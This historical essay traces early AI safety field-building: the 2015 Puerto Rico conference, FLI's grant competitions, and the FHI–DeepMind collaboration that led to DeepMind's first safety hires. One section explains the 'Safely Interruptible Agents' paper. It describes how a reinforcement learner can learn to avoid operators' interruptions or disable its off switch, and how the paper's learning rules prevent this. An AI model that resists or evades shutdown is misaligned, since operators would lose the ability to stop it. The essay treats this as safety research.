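Musk pledged $10 million for research, and FLI was to distribute it. Conn dates his announcement to the end of the conference. Tegmark makes the announcement the climax of the meeting in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, according to SuperSummary's study guide. CSER and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots both date the public announcement to 15 January, so Musk presumably told the people in San Juan first. CSER reported that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

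The pledge was nearly six times Farquhar's estimate of global spending on AI safety in 2014. In July, FLI awarded 37 research teams about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy.

Musk was much blunter than the letter. In a video he warned that some of the bad outcomes were severe and that "you can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur". Popular Science had just published an article scolding other outlets for treating a "pretty bloodless" letter as a warning of doom. After the pledge, its writer added a note admitting that the article had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence.

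### What the participants thought it was for

The journalist's confusion was understandable, because the participants did not agree either. Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* that the aim was to "shift the AI-safety conversation from worrying to working", so that researchers could stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects to start immediately. He made a similar point at the time in *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), a short essay for the website Edge, where he wrote that what people do about AI interested him more than what they think about it. SuperSummary says that, in his account, the conference's main purpose was to make AI safety mainstream.

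Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging too deeply into an applicant's private data. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", and that a few people could look into it, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Krakovna, though a founder of FLI, gave a fairly similar account. She wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines, and she was alarmed by the press's fixation on superintelligence.

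Cecilia Tilli, who worked at FHI and attended the meeting, described the letter in Slate as a request to change the field's research priorities. Her summary of its claims began with the goal of building systems that perceive and act "at (or above) human level". The letter mentions systems that perceive and act, but Tilli added the reference to human level, which was the part that mattered most to the AI risk community.

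Tegmark and Selman could work together because they wanted the same research in the short run, though they disagreed about its purpose. Tegmark thought it would lead to work on superintelligence, whereas Selman considered the near-term problems the important ones. The letter left the question open, and FLI would probably have lost many of the signatures if it had insisted on settling the question in San Juan.

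### The participants who went on to lab safety work

A conference could lead to safety teams by persuading their future members and leaders. The biographies show what several of these people were doing in January 2015.

| Participant | Position in January 2015 | Later safety work at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Doctoral student in statistics at Harvard and co-founder of FLI | Joined DeepMind in 2016 |
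| János Kramár | Researcher and event organiser at FLI | Joined DeepMind, where by 2023 he was publishing on how neural networks work inside |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley | Joined OpenAI in January 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research scientist at Google | Co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and co-led a safety team there from July 2023 |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Stayed at DeepMind and supported its safety research |
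| Laurent Orseau | Research scientist at DeepMind since September 2014 | Published safety research there in 2016 |

Krakovna and Kramár were running the conference, so it cannot have been what first interested them in AI risk. Kramár had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner in 2010 and had organised two workshops on MIRI's research problems in Boston in 2014. Christiano was already blogging about AI and philanthropy. The conference may still have helped all three by introducing them to future employers and colleagues. Krakovna had helped to organise it, and DeepMind's founders were on its committee, which must have been a better introduction than most graduate students get. But the field was so small that people who cared this much about the subject would probably have met researchers at the labs some other way.

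Sutskever is the attendee whom the conference most plausibly persuaded to take AI safety seriously. His biography mentions neural networks and nothing about safety, yet he signed the letter, and in June 2015 he spoke at an FLI dinner for the media in San Francisco with Russell, Shanahan and Tallinn. By the end of the year he had left Google to help found OpenAI. But his main job there was to make AI more capable. He did not lead a safety team until eight and a half years after the conference, and too much had happened by then to credit the conference for it.

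DeepMind already had people with the interest and skills for safety work. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines before he co-founded the company. Orseau had worked there for four months when the conference began, so neither man was recruited through it. The long-term part of the research priorities document cites Orseau's earlier work on agents that are part of the environment they act in. Neither the booklet nor the photograph's caption lists Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, who later led safety research at OpenAI.

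The conference was more likely to have changed minds elsewhere in Google than at DeepMind. The ethics and safety board promised to DeepMind had not yet met. In San Juan, Google's general counsel and people who worked on its policy and AI strategy spent a weekend with academics who took AI risk seriously. It is plausible that this made Google more willing to let DeepMind hire safety researchers, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

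The timing fits FLI's claim, since Farquhar estimated that researchers in industry first became involved in 2015, but it fits several other explanations equally well. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the previous summer. *The AI Wars* (Conn 2015) describes how attitudes changed that year, starting with the book, followed by the conference, two open letters and many articles quoting Musk, Hawking and Gates. Nobody can separate these influences now, partly because the same people were behind several of them.

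Like the 2015 letter, the AAAI panel of 2008–09 was the work of eminent people. Its members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, but they too thought that more research on the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Five years later the labs still had almost no safety researchers, so respectable endorsement was evidently not enough by itself. In 2015 it came with Musk's money, at a time when DeepMind had a rich parent company and founders who already wanted safety research. The conference probably helped the founders start sooner and with less argument from colleagues, but DeepMind would probably have had a safety team eventually without it.

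### Asilomar and the return to Puerto Rico

FLI held a follow-up meeting at Asilomar in California in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop where FLI grantees discussed their progress, followed by a conference of two and a half days. Tegmark's book credits DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and IBM, among others, with significant advances in AI safety between the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings.

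The participants at Asilomar agreed on 23 principles for AI. One was that teams building AI should cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. Competition between labs had become a more pressing problem since San Juan, because DeepMind now had a rival in OpenAI.

When FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019, it wanted to discuss artificial general intelligence and no longer put near-term problems first. Gronlund (2019), in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, pointed to the groups and workshops that had appeared in the previous few years to make current AI safe.

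## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

Musk's pledge of $10 million meant that FLI, a volunteer organisation, had to run an academic grants competition. FLI issued its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, seventeen days after the Puerto Rico conference ended, and named 37 winners on 1 July. It planned to give them about $7 million, of which $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy and the rest from Musk. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains Open Philanthropy's contribution, calls these the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

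The grant money had to go through a university or another nonprofit, so FLI could not pay for a safety researcher at DeepMind. The labs could benefit only later, for example if grantees or their students took jobs there.

### The call and the two rounds

The call, which FLI later republished as *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered two kinds of grant. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would fund a small group of researchers for up to three years. Centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million would fund a new research centre on AI policy and forecasting. Applicants had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, but also accepted work on near-term problems that looked like a first step towards long-term ones.

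Reviewers were to rate each proposal by how much good it could be expected to do per dollar. FLI also wanted to pay for work that nobody else would fund. It warned that a proposal likely to win money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the military research agency DARPA or a company's research budget was generally a poor candidate for a grant.

Applicants had less than six weeks to prepare for the first round, which required a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a CV by 1 March. They did not need to have published anything on the subject, because FLI hoped to attract people from other fields. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* at the end of March that about 300 had applied. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May, with a detailed budget and the names of three referees. Outside experts reviewed the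 proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who had co-written the research priorities document, helped administer the process.

About one applicant in eight won a grant. Among the 75 or so finalists, the odds were about one in two. The competition was harsher in money terms, because the applicants had asked for $105 million in all, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The amounts it lists for the 37 winners add up to $6.7 million, or about six cents for every dollar requested. (FLI's own totals vary, from $7.1 million in the same report to $6.5 million on its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page.)

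The average application was for about $350,000 and the average grant was about $181,000. The average grant falls to about $145,000 without the $1.5 million that Nick Bostrom received for a research centre. Half of the winners got $125,000 or less.

### Why the grants were small

FLI had almost no way to spend the full $6 million of Musk's money available for this round if it approved any one- or two-year projects. It could spend only $2 million a year for three years, and applicants generally asked for an even amount in each year of their project. A one-year project costing $90,000, for example, would use $90,000 of the first year's allowance and leave $90,000 unspent in each of the next two years. A three-year project with the same total cost would use only $30,000 a year.

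Open Philanthropy's money helped with this, because FLI could use it for the shorter projects. Howie Lempel, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who followed the competition, also helped applicants spread their budgets over a longer period, and many agreed.

FLI issued each three-year grant as a series of one-year grants. A committee read each year's progress report and could then stop, cut or increase the money, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015). This let FLI drop weak projects, but it made the grants less secure for professors, who need to know that the salary will last when they want to hire a doctoral student.

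FLI also capped overhead, the charge a university adds to a grant for buildings and administration, at 15%, so more of its money went to research. If a university normally added 50%, research with direct costs of $217,000 would cost a federal agency about $326,000 but FLI only about $250,000. Some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate the lower rate with their university.

FLI pressed hardest for smaller budgets in an email to the finalists. It said it expected $250,000 projects to succeed much more often than $500,000 projects, and $100,000 projects to do better still. It asked the finalists to do whatever they could to lower their budgets. The advice came from the first-round reviewers, who had seen more good proposals than the money could cover.

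The grants were correspondingly small. Twelve of the 37 were below $100,000. Only three project grants exceeded $250,000, although the call for proposals had suggested they might reach $500,000. Open Philanthropy later found that many of the three-year projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

FLI wanted to interest as many researchers as possible in a new subject, and small grants suited that aim, but they also made the competition less attractive to people who could raise money elsewhere. GiveWell reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, perhaps partly because applying took a lot of work for such modest sums. It suggested that this might also explain why few winning projects were on deep learning, the method that DeepMind and Google Brain relied on. FLI's refusal to pay for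 computing facilities probably contributed too.

### What the winners proposed

Several projects studied how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, a problem raised in the research priorities document. Stuart Russell of Berkeley received $342,727 to work on it, the largest of the project grants. A simple method assumes that people always choose the best available way to get what they want, and looks for the preferences that would explain their choices. A machine using this method might infer from people's failure to cure cancer that they do not much want a cure. Russell wanted machines to account for the limits of human ability when inferring preferences. He also proposed to study the machine's own limits, since it would have to decide when to stop deliberating and act.

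Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study people who act against their own preferences. If someone means to work all evening but watches television instead, an algorithm that assumes every choice reflects a preference will infer that they wanted to watch television. Evans planned to build algorithms that accounted for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad planning. Because the same behaviour could come from a love of television or from weak self-control, such an algorithm has to estimate the preference and the weakness together. Evans proposed to test the algorithms' conclusions against people's own judgments of their preferences.

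Paul Christiano received $50,000 for a project on human oversight. A person who approves every decision can keep a machine safe, but this becomes slow and expensive as the machine grows more capable. A machine that pursues a goal without supervision is efficient, but it is dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano proposed an intermediate design, in which the machine would do what its operator would have chosen if consulted. The machine could cause harm if it predicted that choice wrongly, and even a perfect prediction would be of little use on a question too complicated for the operator to judge. His project sought practical ways around both problems.

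MIRI's Benja Fallenstein received $250,000 for mathematical work that included "toy models" of corrigible agents, which accept correction. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 for work much closer to the technology of the day, studying why deep networks succeed or fail and estimating how far to trust each prediction. Image-recognition networks could make mistakes after changes to a picture that no person would notice. With such estimates, a robot could avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when confidence in a prediction was low.

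Bostrom received $1.5 million, 22% of the total, for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre that would devise policies for governments and companies to adopt before superhuman AI arrived. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes other winners' plans to study autonomous weapons, automated trading or taxation in an economy where machines did most of the work. Bart Selman, who had doubted in San Juan that an intelligence explosion was likely, received $24,950 to examine the question using computational complexity theory.

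### Open Philanthropy's money and Amodei's choices

Open Philanthropy hoped that contributing would give it more say in the competition. Around May, it told FLI that it expected to recommend at least $1 million. It settled on $1,186,000 in late June, when its staff attended the panel's final meeting. That amount was enough for FLI to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest.

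Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, joined the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and 10 advanced. Of those 10, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either failed at the final stage or had already withdrawn. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives these figures but does not identify the proposals.

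Open Philanthropy saw the four grants as a sign that Amodei had been a useful member of the panel. His 10 finalists did slightly worse than average, since about half of all finalists won, though 10 are too few to prove much. A better argument in his favour is that Open Philanthropy believed these proposals would have failed in the first round without his support. If so, he found four projects that other reviewers had been ready to reject and that the panel judged worth funding after reading the full proposals.

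When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute $1,186,000, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were "below the bar" for funding. That estimate is plausible, because $1,186,000 divided by eight is about $148,000, almost exactly the average project grant. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought FLI was very unlikely to have funded the extra proposals without this money. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was less sure, because FLI might have kept some of them by cutting the budgets of other projects.

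Many of the people involved already knew one another. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of a GiveWell analyst who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants held or had held positions at FHI, where Dewey worked and which Bostrom ran. MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and another applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. GiveWell disclosed all this, and judged that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety. The list of winners mostly supports that judgment. Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of two of the main AI societies, both received grants, and most of the other grants also went to academics outside the AI risk community, though by far the largest went to Bostrom, the community's best-known philosopher.

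GiveWell was less happy with how FLI had described the applications. FLI was advising Open Philanthropy on how much money the competition needed while also asking it for funding. FLI's early estimate of the number of high-quality proposals was too optimistic, and Open Philanthropy's staff found significantly fewer very strong ones when they read the proposals.

### The 2017 review

Open Philanthropy reviewed its grant in April 2017, when the projects had been running for about a year and a half. Dewey, who had helped run the competition, was by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk and helped assess it. FLI's staff also read the review before publication. Even so, the review is fairly candid about which grants were likely to have made a difference.

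| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the competition; Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some were likely to have happened anyway; Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them |
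| People and groups within effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable; Open Philanthropy later made its own grants to both |

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in several of its verdicts. Taken at face value, the verdicts suggest that about a third of the grants were clearly promising as a way to build the field. The eight grants within effective altruism probably made less difference, because the recipients already cared about AI risk and might well have found funding elsewhere.

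Open Philanthropy reviewed the grantees' own first-year reports. Of the eight or so projects that had been below the bar, six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the whole programme, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The papers averaged a little over one per project, which is respectable for small grants after 18 months. It is harder to know how many would have been written without the grants. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some academics were relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety research.

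FLI had tried to prevent this. Its rules excluded existing research programmes recast to fit the competition, a practice it called "fishing for money", and finalists had to explain how their proposal fitted into their current research. But reviewers could not easily apply the rule. A proposal to study how a program behaves in unfamiliar conditions, for example, could look much the same whether the research was a step towards safer advanced AI or ordinary work on reliability. FLI had also deliberately invited near-term projects, so it had little reason to object when researchers proposed what they already knew how to do.

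Open Philanthropy listed some benefits beyond the grants themselves. Jacob Steinhardt, a grantee and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, used some of the money for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, which Open Philanthropy thought had been good for the field. Russell persuaded the NSF to include language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals, but an NSF official had contacted him partly because of the Puerto Rico letter, so the grant competition may not have been the cause. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the publicity had contributed to a DARPA programme on "explainable" AI, but had no evidence of a connection.

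Open Philanthropy concluded that its own money had probably added little to the competition's wider effects, since the competition would have gone ahead on Musk's money alone. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the $1,186,000, but he was less confident that it had been worth his time.

### What reached the labs

When FLI announced the winners, Dewey told a reporter that most AI research at companies such as Google and Baidu aimed to improve performance. He compared the field to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it does not blow up (Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*). FLI was funding safety research at universities, while the companies were developing the AI systems.

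The projects were also poorly matched to the labs' technology. Judging by the published summaries, only two of the 37 grants, with about 2% of the money, were mainly for research on deep learning. One was Li's, and the other gave Kaj Sotala $20,000 to study whether deep learning systems could learn moral concepts the way people do. Some of the other research could also apply to deep networks, such as Percy Liang's project at Stanford on detecting when a system's assumptions no longer hold. But a lab that wanted to make its existing systems safer in 2016 would have found few results it could use directly.

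At Farquhar's estimate of $300,000 per researcher per year, the same $6.7 million would have paid for about seven safety researchers at a lab for three years. That would have been a large increase, since DeepMind had only three or four at the end of 2016. But in early 2015 the labs had hardly any safety teams to pay for, so this was not a realistic alternative. Even $49,310 could keep a small project going. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this sum, with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

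At least three of the 37 recipients later worked at leading labs:

- Christiano joined OpenAI in January 2017.
- Long Ouyang also went to OpenAI, where he was the first author of a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. FLI had given him $99,750 to study software that writes programs from a user's examples, and that would grasp what the user meant instead of taking the request literally.
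- Ramana Kumar became a safety researcher at DeepMind. He had received $36,750 to study how a program that rewrites itself could trust its successor.

The three grants came to $186,500, less than 3% of the total. All three recipients were early in their careers, and so more likely to change jobs than tenured professors. Christiano would almost certainly have worked on AI safety without his $50,000, because he was already writing about it before the competition began. The grants may have mattered more to Kumar, whose expertise was in checking mathematical proofs by computer, and to Ouyang, who drew on the psychology of language. Ouyang's work at OpenAI had a similar aim to his 2015 proposal, but it came seven years later, and he could have reached the same subject in other ways.

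The competition may have influenced the labs as much through its reviewers as through its winners. Amodei was working in industry when he reviewed the proposals, and he moved to OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety. Open Philanthropy thought the competition might have increased his engagement with the subject, but was not confident of this. He had already been questioning MIRI about AI risk since 2013, but reading the proposals probably showed him better than almost anyone else at a lab what AI safety work academics were ready to do and which problems they were neglecting.

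### The 2018 round

In 2015, FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas looked most promising. It held a second competition in 2018, and wrote in its call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, that the field had grown considerably since the first. Open Philanthropy gave FLI a separate $100,000, mainly to run a call for technical research on AI risk, presumably the 2018 competition.

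The new competition was smaller, with ten projects sharing $2 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The average grant was $200,000, a little more than in 2015. FLI also dropped the wide range of near-term subjects and concentrated on artificial general intelligence.

Evans won again, with $225,000 for a project on extending human reasoning so that people could oversee very capable systems. Stefano Ermon of Stanford also won again, and his two grants bear on the worry about relabelled research. In 2015 he received $250,000 to make probabilistic reasoning more reliable, a subject that mainstream AI researchers had studied for decades. In 2018 he received $100,000 for a project on value alignment, in which machines would infer the aims of several agents at once. The first grant may have drawn him towards the AI risk community's central problem, or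 he may have learned what FLI liked to fund.

Two of the 2018 winners, Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, later went to DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute reported that each received $276,000. Dafoe's grant was for research on how governments and companies should govern AI, and he later did similar work at DeepMind. Hutter's was for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI, an idealised agent that could learn to do well in any environment. His connection with DeepMind long predated the grant, because he had supervised Shane Legg's doctoral thesis.

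## The Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind's first safety hires

FLI's grants could not pay for researchers at DeepMind, but DeepMind's staff were free to work with academics, and in 2016 several of them worked regularly with FHI in Oxford. This arrangement was more modest than the safety board that DeepMind's founders had won from Google, and it gave nobody any power over the company. But it led to a widely reported joint paper, and by the end of the year DeepMind had hired one of FHI's researchers for its small safety team.

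### Meetings in Oxford and London

Researchers from FHI and DeepMind met every week and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. At one seminar, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his work on models of agents. Owain Evans of FHI, who had won one of FLI's larger grants, led a discussion of a new paper from Stuart Russell's group about a machine that helps a person without initially knowing what the person wants.

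FHI had about 24 people at the time, including associates and support staff, and only a few of them did technical work on AI. It also tried to reach machine-learning researchers by running a 22-day series of talks and workshops with MIRI in Berkeley in May and June. The series drew more than fifty people from 25 institutions. The meetings with DeepMind were smaller, but they brought the same people together every week.

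Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher who had helped start effective altruism, also worked with DeepMind on AI safety. The *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* mentions that this collaboration was continuing but doesn't describe it. He was probably advising the company, since his main project that year was a book on existential risk.

### A robot and its off switch

The best-known result of the collaboration was a paper by Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong on how a person could repeatedly stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Armstrong was also a research associate at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

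*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying is more important, so the designers were right to give it the higher reward. But it rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it back inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes.

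A more capable robot might protect its reward by disabling the off switch. It could also learn to rely on human intervention. In its announcement of the paper, the Future of Humanity Institute gave the example of a Mars rover trained on Earth by engineers who put it back whenever it strays out of bounds. The rover should not learn to count on this, because nobody will be on Mars to do it. Armstrong warned that the obvious remedy, deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, changes a machine's behaviour in other unfortunate ways.

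The first part of their solution was to treat an interruption as a change in the robot's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. Instead of the operator picking the robot up, a signal overrides its choice of action and makes it go back inside, as if it had decided to. What the robot learns about carrying boxes therefore stays accurate.

The second part concerns the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both keep an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, the program moves the estimate for the action it has just taken a little way towards a target:

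- **Q-learning:** the reward just received, plus γ times the estimated value of the best action available next.
- **Sarsa:** the reward just received, plus γ times the estimated value of the action the robot really takes next.

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot has just gone outside when the rain starts and the signal sends it back. Q-learning evaluates the decision to go out using the best action available next, carrying a box, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took, going back in for no reward. After enough rainy days, Sarsa's estimate for going outside has fallen, but Q-learning's has not.

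Orseau and Armstrong used a small calculation in their proof that Sarsa fails. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in a safe place, or 1 per step by passing through a place where an operator may interrupt it. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the riskier course is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the safe one is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the riskier course is worth at most 1.75, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it. A simple repair is for the program to update its estimate with the action the agent would have chosen, even when a signal overrides that choice.

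But if the operator stops the robot every time it goes outside, the robot never learns what carrying boxes is worth. The proofs therefore require the off switch to fail at random, though less often over time. For one of the agents in the paper, the chance that a press works after *t* steps is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), so about one press in 14 would still fail after a million steps. Random failures are an odd property for an emergency switch, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether they could die away faster.

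That agent was an idealisation that nobody could build, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Orseau and Armstrong included it to answer a claim, made in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and elsewhere, that a superintelligent machine might resist being switched off because it would lose reward. They proved that even a learner this general need not resist, though their proof does not help anyone build a real system of that kind.

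The method has other limits. A safely interruptible robot acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it would not prepare for a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown and might leave a half-carried box blocking the door. It also has no reason to protect its off switch, and could break the switch by accident. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, called the paper "groundbreaking" but treated interruptibility as one part of the wider problem of corrigibility.

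Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether their approach would work for methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Labs later used such methods to train language models. DeepMind's researchers returned to the question in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple games that test whether an agent behaves safely. In one game, the agent can step on a button that disables its off switch, and a safe agent should ignore the button. Q-learning meets the theoretical standard for this. Sarsa does not, and neither do policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly, though a simple change sometimes fixes them.

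The joint paper attracted far more attention than most conference papers. The Future of Humanity Institute counted more than a hundred media articles about it, and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, pinned tweets about it to their Twitter profiles. Their promotion of a paper on off switches was a useful signal to anyone wondering whether the company would welcome safety researchers.

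### The three hires of 2016

DeepMind hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for its AI safety group late in 2016. Business Insider reported the appointments but could not establish when the group had started. MIRI (2016) mentioned Krakovna's and Leike's moves in its December newsletter. Farquhar estimated that the group had three or four full-time researchers, so these three may have been most of the team.

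Krakovna had studied mathematics and statistics and was doing a doctorate at Harvard when she became involved in the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom had read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. She recalled in *Victoria Krakovna*, a short interview published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), that her involvement convinced her that AI safety was important and led her to help found FLI. Organising its events let her meet AI researchers and follow their progress. She moved her thesis towards machine learning, worked on making its results easier to interpret, and joined DeepMind after finishing her doctorate.

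Her route depended on the AI risk community at almost every stage. The community gave her the reason to work on safety, and FLI's events introduced her to the field. She acknowledged the uncertainty of working on machines that did not yet exist, saying that her research "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless". She stayed involved with FLI and later sat on its board while working at DeepMind.

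Leike became interested in the safety of artificial general intelligence in about 2012, while he was taking a master's degree in Germany and working on software verification. He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he got into the subject by reading about it online. He then did a doctorate on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, under its creator, Marcus Hutter, who had also supervised Legg. No computer could run AIXI, but Leike could prove things about it, and in 2012 it was far from clear what kind of real system might lead to general intelligence.

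After his doctorate, Leike spent about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at FHI, which he had chosen because he wanted to go on doing theory. He changed his mind because DeepMind's Atari-playing program and AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had persuaded him that deep reinforcement learning was promising, and there was very little theory to explain why it worked. Experiments seemed a faster way to make progress, and DeepMind was a better place to do them. He remained an FHI research associate after moving to DeepMind.

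DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, all interviewed Jan Leike. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview with the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called his case unusual because the company was still building up its very small safety team. Few companies have all their founders interview a junior researcher, so the three were probably taking a personal interest in the team.

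Ortega had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to decision-making. He seems to have had no ties to FHI, FLI or MIRI. Two of the three recruits therefore came from the AI risk community, and Ortega came from mainstream machine learning. A year later, all three co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* with Orseau, Legg and others.

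### Later moves from FHI

FHI was well suited to producing recruits for other organisations, although it had not set out to be a training school. It usually hired people on two- or three-year contracts, and Sandberg estimated that it offered extensions to only about 30% of them. The rest had to find work elsewhere after a few years on questions that very few other employers cared about, and as the labs grew, they became an obvious place to go.

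Miles Brundage joined FHI in 2016 as a research fellow in AI policy. In February 2017 he helped organise a workshop on the malicious use of AI, which OpenAI staff were expected to attend. He was the first author of the report that followed a year later, and his co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both of OpenAI. Brundage moved to OpenAI in 2018 as a policy researcher, later led its policy research, and left in October 2024. Leike had made a similar move earlier. While at FHI he won a prize for a paper written with Hutter, Orseau and Tor Lattimore, so he too had worked with someone at the lab before it hired him.

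Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale, came to FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 the programme left Oxford to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe joined DeepMind that year to lead its work on long-term strategy and governance. He and Brundage both joined labs to work on how labs should release their systems and deal with governments and competitors, rather than on technical safety research.

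Some of FHI's interns also went to labs. William Saunders, an intern in 2017, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on economic growth and existential risk, later joined the OpenAI safety team that Leike and Ilya Sutskever led from 2023. Leike had moved to OpenAI in 2021, and he left for Anthropic in May 2024, according to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*.

FHI had difficulty keeping people, but money was not the main reason. Open Philanthropy became its most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. But the faculty was slow to process appointments, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds, so a large part of the second grant went unspent. Sandberg blamed the freeze for the loss of FHI's lead researchers and many of its junior ones. FHI was one of the few academic employers in the field, and the freeze came as the labs were expanding.

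### How much FHI changed at DeepMind

DeepMind's founders recognized independently of FHI that advanced AI might be dangerous. Legg had finished his thesis on superintelligent machines before FHI held its first conference on AI. TIME credits him with leading DeepMind's technical safety team for artificial general intelligence since the company began, although that team must have been small before 2016, if it existed at all.

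Orseau was already interested in these questions before the collaboration. In 2011 he had published work with Mark Ring on agents that tamper with their own source of reward, so he could have written about safety without Oxford's help. But the paper on interruption drew on an idea that Armstrong had been developing since 2010, which was to give an agent a compensating reward so that it would gain nothing by resisting a change. Orseau called Armstrong's creativity and technical skills "essential components to the success of this work". Armstrong's idea led to the joint paper, which in turn led to a test that DeepMind's own safety team built. This sequence is the clearest evidence that FHI affected what the company studied.

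That influence on research seems to have been fairly narrow. By 2019 DeepMind's technical safety team had three parts. One studied the incentives agents might have in different situations, which was close to Armstrong's interests. Another examined how existing agents made decisions. Leike led the third, which trained agents on human judgments of their behaviour, an approach he had pursued in a joint project with OpenAI. He had left FHI partly because he no longer thought theory was the best way forward, so his later research is poor evidence for FHI's intellectual influence.

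FHI's part in recruiting him is also uncertain. He had cared about the subject for about four years before he arrived there, and he already knew Orseau through their joint work. Hutter's former students and collaborators could have brought him to DeepMind without FHI. Still, FHI gave him six months of paid work on AI safety in Oxford when very few such jobs existed, and its staff met with DeepMind's every week. Krakovna did not need FHI's help, since she knew DeepMind's founders through the Puerto Rico conference.

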